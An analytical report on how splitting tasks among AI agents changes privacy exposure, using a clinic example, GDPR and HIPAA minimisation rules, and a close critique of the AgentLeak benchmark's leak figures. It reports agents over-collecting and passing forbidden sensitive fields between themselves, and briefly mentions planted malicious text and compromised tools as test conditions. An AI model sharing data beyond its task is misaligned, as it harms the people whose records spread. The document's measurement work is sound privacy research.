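# Why splitting a task among AI agents can expose more information in total

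## What a system of agents exposes, and to whom

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools, a memory or messages to other agents. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Splitting the task can reduce the amount of sensitive data each agent holds but increase the total amount that somebody could read. Whether this happens depends on what the agents send one another and who can see those messages.

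An AI agent runs in a loop, as Lahjouji and Colaco explain in *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems: the model reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. Along the way it may query a database, pass arguments to an outside service and save notes for a later session. When models only answered questions, an organisation could protect privacy by filtering the answer. An agent handles sensitive data long before there is an answer to filter, and the user sees few of its steps, so Lahjouji and Colaco treat privacy as a property of the whole execution.

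Designers mostly split tasks for reasons unrelated to privacy. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026), a system is more modular and capable when one agent plans, another retrieves information, and others track progress or produce drafts. In a common arrangement, a coordinator divides the task and hands the parts to workers.

Splitting a task can also protect privacy. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, gives the example of a system that proofreads and sends email replies. Proofreading can be done without the recipient's name, while sending requires the name but no analysis of the text. Two agents could each receive only the information needed for their step, whereas one agent doing both would see everything.

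When agents split a task, they have to pass its parts between them. A channel is any path on which data leaves an agent's private working text. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for leaks inside multi-agent systems, lists seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, the arguments an agent sends to a tool, the results the tool returns, shared memory, logs, and files. A coordinator's instruction to a worker and the worker's report are both messages. In shared memory, one agent writes data that others read later, perhaps in another session.

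A recipient is any agent, tool, store or person that a piece of data reaches. An observer is any party who can read one or more channels, and observers are easy to overlook because nobody addresses data to them. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that only messages and reads of shared memory name an addressee in the execution traces they study. A log entry exposes a value without naming anyone. The AEPD describes calls to internet services as "de facto partial outputs", meaning that data leaves the organisation without the user seeing it.

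### A clinic with twelve fields

Suppose a clinic keeps twelve fields on each patient: name, date of birth, phone number, home address, emergency contact, preferred times, appointment time, policy number, procedure code, diagnosis, medication and clinical notes. It wants software to move a follow-up appointment, check that the insurer will cover it and send a reminder. Scheduling needs three fields (name, preferred times, appointment time). Insurance needs five (name, date of birth, policy number, procedure code, diagnosis). The reminder needs two (phone number, appointment time).

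A single agent that loads the record and does all three jobs holds 12 field copies. If a coordinator loads the record and passes each of three workers only the fields its job needs, the system holds 12 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 22 copies. If the coordinator forwards the full record to each worker, the system holds 4 × 12 = 48. If the clinic instead lets each worker fetch its own fields from the database, no agent holds the full record and the system holds 3 + 5 + 2 = 10.

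| Design | Agents holding data | Field copies | Most fields in any one agent | Field copies sent between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Coordinator passes only what each worker needs | 4 | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Coordinator passes the full record | 4 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Workers fetch their own fields | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

With the careful coordinator, the average agent holds 5.5 fields, less than half of the single agent's twelve, but the number of copies has nearly doubled. The coordinator still holds all twelve fields, so the per-agent risk, meaning what one agent alone could reveal, has fallen only for the workers. Only the design in which workers fetch their own data has both fewer copies and lower per-agent risk than the single agent. In that design, no agent ever touches four of the fields (home address, emergency contact, medication, clinical notes). The workers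 still need to know which patient to look up, but a record number that means nothing outside the clinic would be enough.

These counts leave out logs and the clinic's database, which holds the record in every design. Each field copy reached its agent through a transfer, so a log that keeps every transfer in full, including database reads, doubles the four counts to 24, 44, 96 and 20. The log also gathers the fields in one place, so its administrator can read all eight distinct fields that the three jobs used, even when workers fetch their own fields and none holds more than five. The AEPD describes a similar effect when one language model serves several activities, because its logs store the prompts from all of them and become collection points for personal information.

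### Exposure, leak and harm

Sensitive data is exposed to an observer when that observer could read or infer it, so anyone describing a diagnosis as exposed needs to specify to whom. A leak is an exposure that the rules for that channel or recipient do not allow. Harm occurs only if someone who should not read the data later does so, or if someone uses it against the patient.

El Yagoubi and colleagues similarly distinguish three things: an agent's internal processing of data, which the task requires but which creates risk; unauthorised transmission across a trust boundary; and actual access or exploitation by an unauthorised party. Their benchmark measures leaks as a proxy for possible harm. This is a sensible measure, but a leak rate of one half does not mean that half the patients were harmed. If the clinic's coordinator sends all twelve fields of a record to the reminder worker when the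 rule allows two, ten fields have leaked, but harm begins when someone such as a contractor browsing the logs reads the diagnosis.

The same authors distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping outsiders out, from data minimisation, which means giving each recipient only the data its task needs, however trustworthy the recipient. A clinic with 48 field copies behind excellent encryption may keep its data confidential but minimise it badly. A clinic whose workers fetch ten fields and write them to a log on an open web server minimises its data but fails to keep it confidential. El Yagoubi and colleagues report auditing a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. No outsider had seen anything, and an audit of the confirmation alone would have found no problem.

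Whether an internal message like that violates anyone's privacy depends on what privacy is. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed an influential answer for problems such as public surveillance. Under contextual integrity, information should flow as the norms of its context allow. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives such a norm five parameters: the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidence or legal compulsion. Changing one parameter can make a proper flow improper. For example, a clinic may send a patient's diagnosis to an insurer, in confidence, to support a claim, but it should not send the diagnosis to the company that delivers its text messages.

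Contextual integrity is a theory of whether information flows are appropriate, not a theory of secrecy, and Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with data minimisation. Medical secrecy, for example, serves the purpose of medicine, because patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. But the same purpose can favour passing information on, even against a patient's wishes, for instance to public health officials tracing a contagious disease.

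This is slightly at odds with El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, which cites contextual integrity as its foundation but applies what its designers call a strict data minimisation perspective. The two standards can give different results. For example, a worker agent that checks for drug interactions might receive a clinical note that turns out to contain nothing relevant. Under strict minimisation that is a leak, but on Nissenbaum's account it may be ordinary medical practice. There are also no settled norms for what a software agent, such as one that sends reminders, may know. The AEPD suggests picturing a person or a contractor doing the same job, which is a workable starting point. An office assistant who sends reminders would get a list of phone numbers and times, but not the patients' charts.

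### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a principle it calls data minimisation. The article treats security against unauthorised access, loss and damage as a separate principle, "integrity and confidentiality", so complying with one does not satisfy the other. The controller, roughly the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must also be able to show that it complies.

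Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the controller to put these principles into practice through appropriate technical and organisational measures, both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. By default, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and how accessible they are. The controller must also prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes action to allow it.

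The two articles do not mention agents or limit the number of copies. They apply purpose by purpose, and a lawyer could argue over whether the clinic's three workers serve three purposes or one. The AEPD applies minimisation both to the processing as a whole and to each operation within it, as its email example illustrates. On that reading, forwarding the full record to the reminder worker fails the minimisation test even if the clinic as a whole is entitled to the record. However, this is one national authority's guidance, not the wording of the regulation. The British regulator, the ICO, has so far been more general. Its January 2026 report on agentic AI, *Tech futures*, finds that the design and architecture of an agentic system affect how data protection law applies, and lists systems connected to databases they do not need as an example of poor implementation.

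The "minimum necessary" standard under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is a comparable rule. An organisation covered by the act "must make reasonable efforts" to limit health information to the minimum needed for its purpose, according to the regulation as quoted by NCVHS (2016), a federal advisory committee on health data. The limit applies to information the organisation uses internally, discloses or requests from others. For internal use, the organisation's policies must identify which people or classes of people need access, to which categories of information and under what conditions, according to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS). A hospital may give staff involved in treatment access to the entire record, but its policy must state this explicitly and justify it.

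The minimum necessary standard has six exceptions. It does not apply to disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment; disclosures to the patient; uses the patient has authorised; uses or disclosures that HIPAA's own administrative rules require; disclosures to the department for enforcement; or uses that other law requires. The treatment exception is wide enough to let the clinic's agents pass a full record to a specialist who is about to treat the patient.

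HHS also lets organisations use standard protocols for routine disclosures but requires them to review others individually. A fixed form that sends five fields to an insurer is clearly routine. A delegation message that a language model writes anew each time is harder to classify, and the guidance, written in 2002 and 2003, predates such messages.

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their strict definition as consistent with both laws, which they summarize as limiting internal sharing to what is strictly necessary. That summary overstates HIPAA, which requires "reasonable efforts" and makes an exception for treatment. An internal message that counts as a leak on their benchmark may well be a warning sign to a compliance officer, but it does not by itself prove a breach of the law.

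### Three meanings of "total"

"More exposure in total" can mean at least three things, and they do not always move together.

Total exposure can be measured by counting copies and recipients, as in the clinic table. This is easy and doesn't require guessing who might attack the system. But a copy count treats a phone number and a psychiatric diagnosis alike. It can also rise without anyone learning anything new. For example, an observer who can read the coordinator's working text learns twelve fields whether the system holds 22 copies or 48.

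It can be the chance that at least one channel leaks. Suppose that each of n channels leaks in a given run with probability p, and that the leaks are independent, so that a leak in one channel makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. A single channel stays clean with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

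1 − (1 − p)^n.

If channels leak independently and each has a probability p = 10% of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with one channel, 27% with three and 52% with seven. Splitting a task may also lower p, but p has to fall far enough to offset the added channels. If a single agent's only output leaks in 40% of runs, a system with four independent channels is less likely to leak only if each channel leaks in fewer than about 12% of runs.

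The formula assumes that channels leak independently, which is a strong assumption. If seven channels each leak in 10% of runs, and always in the same runs, the total is 10%, the same as for one channel. If no two channels ever leak in the same run, the total is 70%. The total is lower than the formula's answer when leaks are positively correlated and higher when they are negatively correlated.

In real systems, leaks in different places seem to be largely correlated. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models from 2024 between October 2025 and January 2026, and found leaks in 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of inter-agent messages and 46.7% of shared memories. If these leaks were independent, multiplying the three chances of not leaking would predict that about 88% of runs leak somewhere, which overstates the measured figure of 68.9%. The measured figure is barely above the rate for messages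 alone, so almost every run that leaked did so in its messages. A common cause would explain this, since any excess information the coordinator puts in a message can then pass into memory and the final output.

Even a correct figure of this kind doesn't measure how much information leaked, because a run that leaked one phone number counts the same as a run that leaked the whole record.

In the strictest sense, total exposure is everything a specified observer could learn by combining all the channels it can read. This measure comes closest to what a patient would care about, but it is by far the hardest to work out because it includes inference. A procedure code for dialysis reveals kidney disease even without the diagnosis field. Fragments can also reveal more together than separately. In a mild case, someone who reads both the scheduling worker's and the reminder worker's messages can match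 the appointment times and link a name to a phone number. The AEPD gives a related warning against a "merely additive" view of these systems, because their components interact in ways that can create new weaknesses or amplify old ones.

A single design change can therefore raise one total and lower another. Suppose the clinic replaces its one agent with the careful coordinator and three workers, and keeps no logs. The number of copies rises from 12 to 22. The chance of at least one leak may rise or fall, depending on how each channel performs. An intruder who breaks into the reminder worker gets two fields instead of the twelve held by the old single agent, but there are now four agents to break into.

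### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a clinic runs two agents, a coordinator and a worker, on one server and in one account, and the same administrator can read everything either of them does. If the coordinator passes the full patient record to the worker, the administrator learns nothing new, because the split has only added a copy. But an intruder who can reach only the worker, perhaps through a malicious web page that the worker opens, can now get twelve fields instead of none. El Yagoubi and colleagues would count the surplus fields as a leak in either case, because internal sharing enlarges the target for a later theft. Ogundoyin and Ikram would first ask whether the worker had permission for those fields. That seems the better question to start with, though it assumes that somebody has written the permissions down.

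Ogundoyin and Ikram hold that possession of information by an authorised agent is not a violation, so if the insurance worker reads a diagnosis, checks the cover and returns only "approved", it has leaked nothing. If the scheduling worker receives the diagnosis, which it has no legitimate need for, the leak happens on delivery, even if the worker never repeats it. An agent can also reveal a diagnosis without repeating it. If the scheduling worker reads "suspected tumour" and then books an urgent double slot in the oncology department, anyone who sees the calendar can guess the diagnosis.

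Data can also arrive in a form the recipient cannot use. If software replaces the policy number with a code before the message reaches the reminder worker, and the worker has no key, the number has crossed a boundary but the worker cannot read it. Ogundoyin and Ikram count this as a crossing without a leak. Whether the number has leaked again depends on the observer, because an administrator with both the message log and the key can still read it.

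Some exposure is proper. If the clinic adds a worker that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, the medication list goes to one more recipient. That creates more copies and more places an intruder might look, but the patient would expect each of these flows and the law allows them. A clinic may have good reason to accept the extra exposure, which is a leak only where a rule forbids it.

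### The argument in four premises

The case that splitting a task can expose more in total rests on four premises.

1. Splitting lowers what each agent holds or reveals.
2. Splitting adds channels and recipients.
3. More data crosses those channels than the task needs.
4. Some observer can read what crosses, or combine it.

If all four hold, some observer can learn things from the split system that it could not have learned from the single agent, even though each of the split system's agents looks safer on its own than the single agent did. The lower per-agent risk makes the extra exposure easy to miss, though it does not cause it. An auditor who examines the agents one at a time, or reads only the final answer, sees an improvement.

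The argument depends mostly on the claim that agents pass on more data than each job requires. A coordinator that passes on only what is required still multiplies copies, but it leaks nothing under a rule of minimisation, and any dispute would be about whether convenience justifies the extra copies. How much real agents over-share has to be measured by experiment, and the answer may change from one generation of models to the next.

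Splitting the task exposes more only to observers who could not already see inside the single agent. An administrator who reads every prompt learned all twelve fields before the split and learns no more after it. The observers who learn more are those who gain access through the split: anyone who can read the new message queue or shared memory, an outside company that runs one of the workers, or an intruder who breaks into the least protected worker.

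Adding agents also does not always increase what passes between them. When the clinic's workers fetch their own fields, the system has three agents instead of one, but they pass no patient fields to each other and no job receives more than it needs. The system then holds fewer copies than the single agent did, and an observer who reads every channel finds eight different fields, compared with twelve in the single agent's working text.

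## One agent against two: a paired measurement of leaks

Only experiments can show how much agents over-share when they split a task. The most direct one so far is AgentLeak, a benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues that gives the same task to one agent and to a pair of agents and checks both for leaks. The pair's final answer leaked less often than the single agent's, but the messages between the two agents leaked so often that the pair's overall leak rate was 1.6 times the single agent's. The benchmark counts more channels for the pair than for the single agent, which makes this ratio less reliable.

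### The scenarios and the detector

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each has a task, such as booking a follow-up appointment and checking the patient's insurance, and a "vault" of sensitive fields. The median vault holds 29 fields, of which the task needs three. Two specialists in the domain rated how necessary each field was on a four-point scale, and a field became "allowed" only if both thought the task at least probably required it. The raters mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.75 and 0.82 depending on the domain (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

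Half of the scenarios involve no attacker. In a quarter, a weak attacker plants malicious text in something the agents read, such as a web page. In the remaining quarter, a strong attacker controls a tool or one of the agents.

Five models from 2024 (Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) each ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. El Yagoubi and colleagues dropped 21 runs that timed out or had incomplete records, leaving 4,979 pairs. Because both runs in a pair use the same scenario and model, differences between scenarios or models cannot explain the results. But the pairs reuse the same 1,000 scenarios for all five models, so the paper's narrow confidence intervals probably overstate its precision. The paper also has a table that labels 400 scenarios as single-agent and 600 as multi-agent,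 which is hard to reconcile with this paired design.

A run counts as leaking if at least one field outside the allowed set appears in a channel. The detector first searches for unique marker strings planted in the data, then for recognisable formats such as credit card numbers. For everything else, it uses a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to check whether a passage conveys a protected field in other words. Without this check, the detector would miss a message that a patient is "being treated for diabetes" if the vault held only the diagnosis code. El Yagoubi and colleagues classify 82% of detected leaks as paraphrases. But that percentage is based on 226 leaks, while about 3,430 runs leaked, so it can describe only a small part of the data.

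On 1,000 test passages, the judge flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones and missed 7.4% of the leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues infer that their leak rates are lower bounds, but this is only true of high rates. Suppose the judge makes one decision per channel in each run. If t is the true leak rate, the observed rate is

0.926t + 0.048(1 − t).

An observed rate of 68.8% then implies a true rate of 72.9%, but an observed rate of 27.2% implies a true rate of 25.5%, because false alarms outnumber misses when the true rate is below about 39%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose final outputs leaked in 3.3% of runs, false alarms could account for every leak the judge found. These corrections are too small to change the overall pattern. A domain expert reviewed 100 detected leaks, half of them from internal channels, and confirmed 94.

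### Cleaner answers, leakier messages

| Channel | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | does not exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | does not exist | 46.7% |
| Any channel scored | 43.2% | 68.9% |

When the task was split between two agents, leaks in the final answers were more than a third lower, but leaks across everything the benchmark scored were 60% higher.

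The messages leaked more often than the outputs for every model, though the models differed a great deal. In the table below, the any-channel rate is the output rate plus the rate of runs that leaked only internally.

| Model | Final output | Messages | Any channel scored | Leaking runs with a clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78% |
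| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 51% |

A clean output is weak evidence that nothing leaked earlier in the run. Of the five models, GPT-4o leaked second least in its outputs but second most in its messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both, but when one of its runs did leak, the final answer was clean 88% of the time, the highest rate of the five.

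The ranking of domains also depends on which leaks are counted. Law had the most runs with leaks in the final output (35.0%), followed by corporate work (29.3%), healthcare (24.7%) and finance (19.8%). When leaks through any channel are counted, healthcare had the highest rate (87.1%), followed by law (69.9%), finance (64.7%) and corporate work (53.9%). El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that training data about financial regulation may explain the lower rate in finance's final outputs, but they did not test this.

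The averages are more reliable than any single model's rate, because the paper and its project page give different breakdowns by model. In March 2026 the project page by El Yagoubi and colleagues listed Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the five models, but neither appears in the paper. The page's message leak rates ranged from 65.4% to 71.2%, while the paper's range from 28.1% to 96.2%. The two tables therefore cannot describe the same runs, although their averages match. The paper's breakdown is the better guide because it also gives the number of runs for each model.

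An auditor who reads only final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. About 3,430 of the 4,979 runs leaked somewhere, and in 2,076 of those the output was clean but the messages or the memory leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that such audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that percentage is the 2,076 runs divided by all runs, including those that did not leak. The higher figure strengthens their point that output audits miss many leaks.

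### How far the leaks overlap

If the channels leaked independently, 88% of runs would leak, but the measured figure is 68.9%. The gap comes from the 31.2% of runs in which the messages were clean. Independent leaks in memory alone would affect 46.7% of those runs, or 14.6% of all runs. In fact, allowing for rounding, at most 0.2% of all runs, or ten runs, leaked in memory or the final output but not in the messages.

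The other channels almost never leaked unless the messages did. When the messages leaked, the memory also leaked in about two thirds of runs and the output in about two fifths. Pooling models that rarely leak with models that often do would alone produce some correlation, but the pattern also holds within each model. The table shows that the rate of leaks in at least one channel is never more than 0.4 points above the rate for messages.

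In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a second group of researchers replayed the same records with a filter on the final output only. Output leaks fell from 27.2% to 2.9%, but the share of runs that leaked anywhere fell only from 68.9% to 68.8%. The rate for messages and memory combined was 68.8%, the same as for messages alone. Because the replay edits finished transcripts, it cannot show how agents would behave if a filter were running while they worked, but this doesn't affect the measurement of overlap.

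Memory therefore added a channel without adding leaking runs. In these tests, total exposure, at least when measured as the chance of any leak, depended almost entirely on what the coordinator and the worker wrote to each other. An auditor who read only the messages would have caught at least 99.7% of the leaking runs. It is harder to say why memory leaks coincided so consistently with message leaks. Surplus data in a message may well spread from there, but the same pattern would appear if memory mostly stored copies of the messages.

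The nesting applies to runs but may not apply to individual fields. The benchmark recorded only whether each channel leaked in each run, so a memory could contain a salary that never appeared in the messages without changing the count. El Yagoubi and colleagues designed a score that weights a diagnosis at 1.0 and a phone number at 0.5, but did not calculate it for the main experiment because of the cost.

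The published leak rate is consistent with very different amounts of leaked data. A median scenario has 26 forbidden fields. If each appeared in a message independently with a probability of 4.4%, about 69% of runs would leak, with an average of 1.1 forbidden fields per run. If the agents instead sent the entire vault in 69% of runs and no forbidden fields in the others, the average would be 18.

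The only counts of leaked items come from a demonstration where each model ran a three-agent investment advice program once. An average of 6.6 items leaked per run: 3.0 in messages, 1.6 in tool calls, 1.0 in tool results, 1.0 in memory and none in the final output. But El Yagoubi and colleagues deliberately built flaws into the program, such as an instruction to check clients' bank account numbers with a calculator tool, so these counts don't show how much a typical program leaks.

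### Whether the single agent got a fair test

The single agent's 43.2% covers one channel, while the pair's 68.9% covers three. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison of final outputs, in which the pair leaked less, the "fair" one. They defend the larger total by arguing that a single agent has no other agent to write to and no memory to share, so its score for those channels is zero by construction.

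That is true of messages, but a single agent also calls tools, receives results and writes logs. The main experiment scored none of these for either setup. A single agent may also keep a memory between sessions. So 43.2% is the leak rate for the single agent's output only, and its total leak rate could be a good deal higher.

A smaller test in the same paper suggests how much higher. On a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent forbidden data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The logs, which included the agents' reasoning, leaked even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool calls and 85% for logs. If single agents produced these numbers, a single agent leaks in its tool calls about as often as a pair leaks in its messages, and the 1.6-fold increase could disappear. If pairs produced them, there is no evidence either way about the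 single agent's tool calls. No version of the paper specifies whether the test used single agents or pairs. This can't be inferred from the outputs either, because they leaked in almost no cases, which matches neither the 43.2% for single agents nor the 27.2% for pairs.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single agents take in more data than they need. For example, an agent that needs two laboratory values can request either those two fields or the patient's whole record. All 1,182 cases could be completed without out-of-scope data, and none involved an attacker. The rate of over-collection ranged from 6.8% of cases for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. For two models from later in 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 20.6% and 48.2%. Models that completed more tasks also tended to over-collect more. AgentLeak would count none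 of this over-collection as a leak for a single agent unless the data appeared in its answer.

Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSCOPE*, tracked data through one personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, contacts and files. For example, when the user asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is sick, it checks her calendar and also sees her fertility treatment appointments. Across 62 scenarios and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 24% to 40% of final outputs leaked private information, but 82% to 94% of scenarios had a privacy violation at some stage.

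These totals are higher than AgentLeak's total for two agents, but the two benchmarks count different things. Ngong and colleagues also count violations in the user's request, which the researchers wrote themselves, so part of their total doesn't reflect the agent's behavior. The totals also vary greatly with the detection method. For GPT-5, a language model acting as judge found violations in 82% of scenarios, while keyword matching found them in 53%. Even the lower figure is well above the rate for final outputs. The rate for AgentLeak's single agents would probably have been higher than 43.2% if they had been scored at every stage.

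The channels should arguably be counted unequally. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, points out that a single agent's reasoning sits in a short-lived context, whereas agents in a group often coordinate by storing reasoning in shared memory or logs, which others can search later. This difference holds when the single agent's operator keeps no detailed logs. But many operators record every prompt and step to find faults, and in those cases the single agent's reasoning lasts just as long.

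Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) recommends judging an agent by the full record of what it retrieved, what it did and who received the data. AgentLeak comes close to doing this for the pair of agents but not for the single agent. A matched test would score every channel in both the one-agent and two-agent setups.

Until somebody runs that test, the answer depends on the observer. Someone who can read only the traffic between agents would find nothing in a single-agent system and a leak in 68.8% of the two-agent runs, so zero is the right baseline for that observer. For an administrator who can read the single agent's entire working text, AgentLeak does not show any increase.

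### Why the final answers leaked less

The other half of the result, the fall in output leaks from 43.2% to 27.2%, is also uncertain. El Yagoubi and colleagues first suggest that coordination spreads the workload so that no single output carries all of it. They later concede that the prompts may be responsible, because the coordinator in the two-agent setup received a more structured breakdown of the task. This may have made the answers shorter and more focused, and shorter answers have less room for a diagnosis that should have been left out, regardless of how many agents produce them.

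Giving the single agent the same structured instructions would separate the two explanations, but El Yagoubi and colleagues have left that test for later. If the single agent's output rate then fell to around 27%, the benefit would have come from better prompting, which doesn't require a second agent. The clinic could tell its one agent to schedule first, then check the insurance, then write the reminder, and get the cleaner answers without any messages between agents that could leak information.

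### Attacks do not explain the high message rate

In separate tests, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran scenarios without attackers on four popular frameworks (software kits for building agents). Messages leaked in 28% of runs on MetaGPT, 29% on LangChain, 33% on CrewAI and 35% on AutoGPT. These rates are about half the 68.8% in the main experiment. The researchers attribute the difference to attacks, which were included in half of the main experiment's scenarios.

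The main experiment's own breakdown contradicts this:

| Scenarios | Final output | Messages | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Weak attack | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Strong attack | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Attacks made hardly any difference, and messages leaked slightly less often under a strong attack than under none. A trial of a message filter also suggests that attacks have little effect. Two thirds of its 120 scenarios included an attack, yet the internal channels leaked in only 31.5% of runs without the filter.

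So the gap must come from something else, perhaps the choice of scenarios or the way the test program passes context from one agent to the next. Either would matter a great deal for the argument, because it would mean that the same models can leak in about 30% or about 70% of runs depending on how they are connected. If messages leaked at the lower rate, and the other leaks still occurred only in runs where a message also leaked, the total for two agents would be lower than the single agent's 43.2%. That comparison would mix different sets of scenarios, so it supports only limited conclusions, but it does mean that the factor of 1.6 is specific to one setup. That setup had one worker, and larger networks may well behave differently.

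Because attacks have only a weak effect, the paper's attack success rate of 79.9% overstates what they add. An attack "succeeds" if any forbidden field leaks in any channel during an attacked run, but at least 69.3% of runs leaked with no attacker present, so most of those successes would probably have happened anyway. A designer who blocked attackers would still have most of the leaks.

### Whether sharing between trusted agents counts

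El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that an agent can break the rule of data minimisation even when the coordinator and the worker belong to the same organisation and no outsider sees their messages. A scheduling agent does so, for example, if it passes on a full medical history when only the appointment date matters. They do not claim that every such message breaches confidentiality, and they accept that an organisation which fully trusts its agents and secures its logs might tolerate the practice.

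By that strict standard, AgentLeak is good evidence that agents built on models from 2024 often shared more data with each other than the task required. It is weaker evidence that one agent would have been better, because a single agent that loads 29 fields for a task that needs three also breaks a strict rule of minimisation. Zhang and colleagues count this kind of intake as a leak.

If only leaks to the user count, the same data support the opposite conclusion. Two agents leaked to the user in 27.2% of runs and one agent in 43.2%, so either splitting the task or the prompts that came with the split reduced these leaks.

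A third view, close to that of Ogundoyin and Ikram, is that a message leaks only if the worker had no permission to receive its contents. The paper by El Yagoubi and colleagues is ambiguous about what is permitted. Its formal definition exempts the fields that the task needs, and it gives the example of a scheduling agent that may know the patient's name. But a box of definitions in one version of the paper treats all the data in the vault as unauthorised for sharing between agents. If the detector followed the box, it would have counted a leak even when the coordinator passed on only the name.

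The replay in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* gives some reason to worry that AgentLeak counts necessary sharing as leaks. In the first test, which filtered only the final output, 68.8% of runs leaked somewhere. A second test, on a held-out part of the same records, checked specifically for forbidden fields. Under an output-only policy, 67.2% of runs were acceptable, which leaves 32.8% with a violation. The two tests may simply detect leaks differently, but the gap could also mean that in about half of the runs AgentLeak counts as leaking, the agents shared only what the task needed.

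## How the number and arrangement of agents change who receives data

When a coordinator has one worker, a message between agents has only one possible recipient. In a larger system, the recipient can pass the message on, so information such as a diagnosis can reach agents the coordinator never wrote to. How far it spreads depends on which agents can write to each other and how much each one repeats.

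### Who can reach whom

In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with every worker, but the workers cannot write to one another. In a chain, each agent writes only to the agents before and after it. Joining the two ends of a chain makes a circle. In a tree, the top agent is linked to a few agents below it, and each of those is linked to a few more. A hierarchy is a tree in which the upper agents manage the lower ones. In a fully connected arrangement, often called peer-to-peer, every agent can write to every other.

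With seven agents, the arrangements compare as follows. A step is one message from an agent to a neighbour.

| Arrangement | Links | Neighbours per agent | Average steps between two agents | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 1 or 2 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Hierarchy (two branches per manager) | 6 | 1 to 3 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Circle | 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Star | 6 | 1 (worker) or 6 (coordinator) | 1.7 | 2 |
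| Fully connected | 21 | 6 | 1.0 | 1 |

If every agent forwards everything, a diagnosis reaches all six other agents in any of these arrangements. The arrangement affects how many agents receive it only when agents hold something back. If each agent instead passes the diagnosis to each neighbour with a probability of one half, independently, an agent d steps away receives it with probability (1/2)^d when only one path leads there. A diagnosis that starts at the end of the chain then reaches 1.0 other agents on average. One that starts with a worker reaches 1.25 agents in the hierarchy and 1.75 in the star. If it starts with the star's coordinator, it reaches 3. In the fully connected group it reaches more than 3, because agents that don't get it directly from the first agent can still get it from others.

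### Recipients introduced by the arrangement

Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how often sensitive data reaches agents that were added only to enlarge a system. They ran each of 485 scenarios from the benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues in six systems, the smallest of which was the original coordinator and worker. The main experiment used one model, Qwen3-32B from 2025, and one framework, LangGraph. In each scenario, they tracked a single value that the release policy prohibited the agents from disclosing.

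An agent counts as a recipient introduced by the arrangement if it was not one of the original two. The larger systems gave agents new roles but did not extend anybody's permissions, so no added agent was ever allowed to receive the tracked value. These are the results without an attacker:

| System | Agents added to the original two | Scenarios in which the value reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
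| Coordinator and one worker | 0 | 0% |
| Star of seven | 5 | 35.3% |
| Fully connected, four agents | 2 | 45.6% |
| Fully connected, seven agents | 5 | 44.1% |
| Fully connected, ten agents | 8 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy of seven | 5 | 49.9% |

The highest rate in this experiment, 52.2%, came from the hierarchy with an attacker inside the system. Attacks made little difference here too, since the rate was only about two points lower in the same hierarchy without an attacker.

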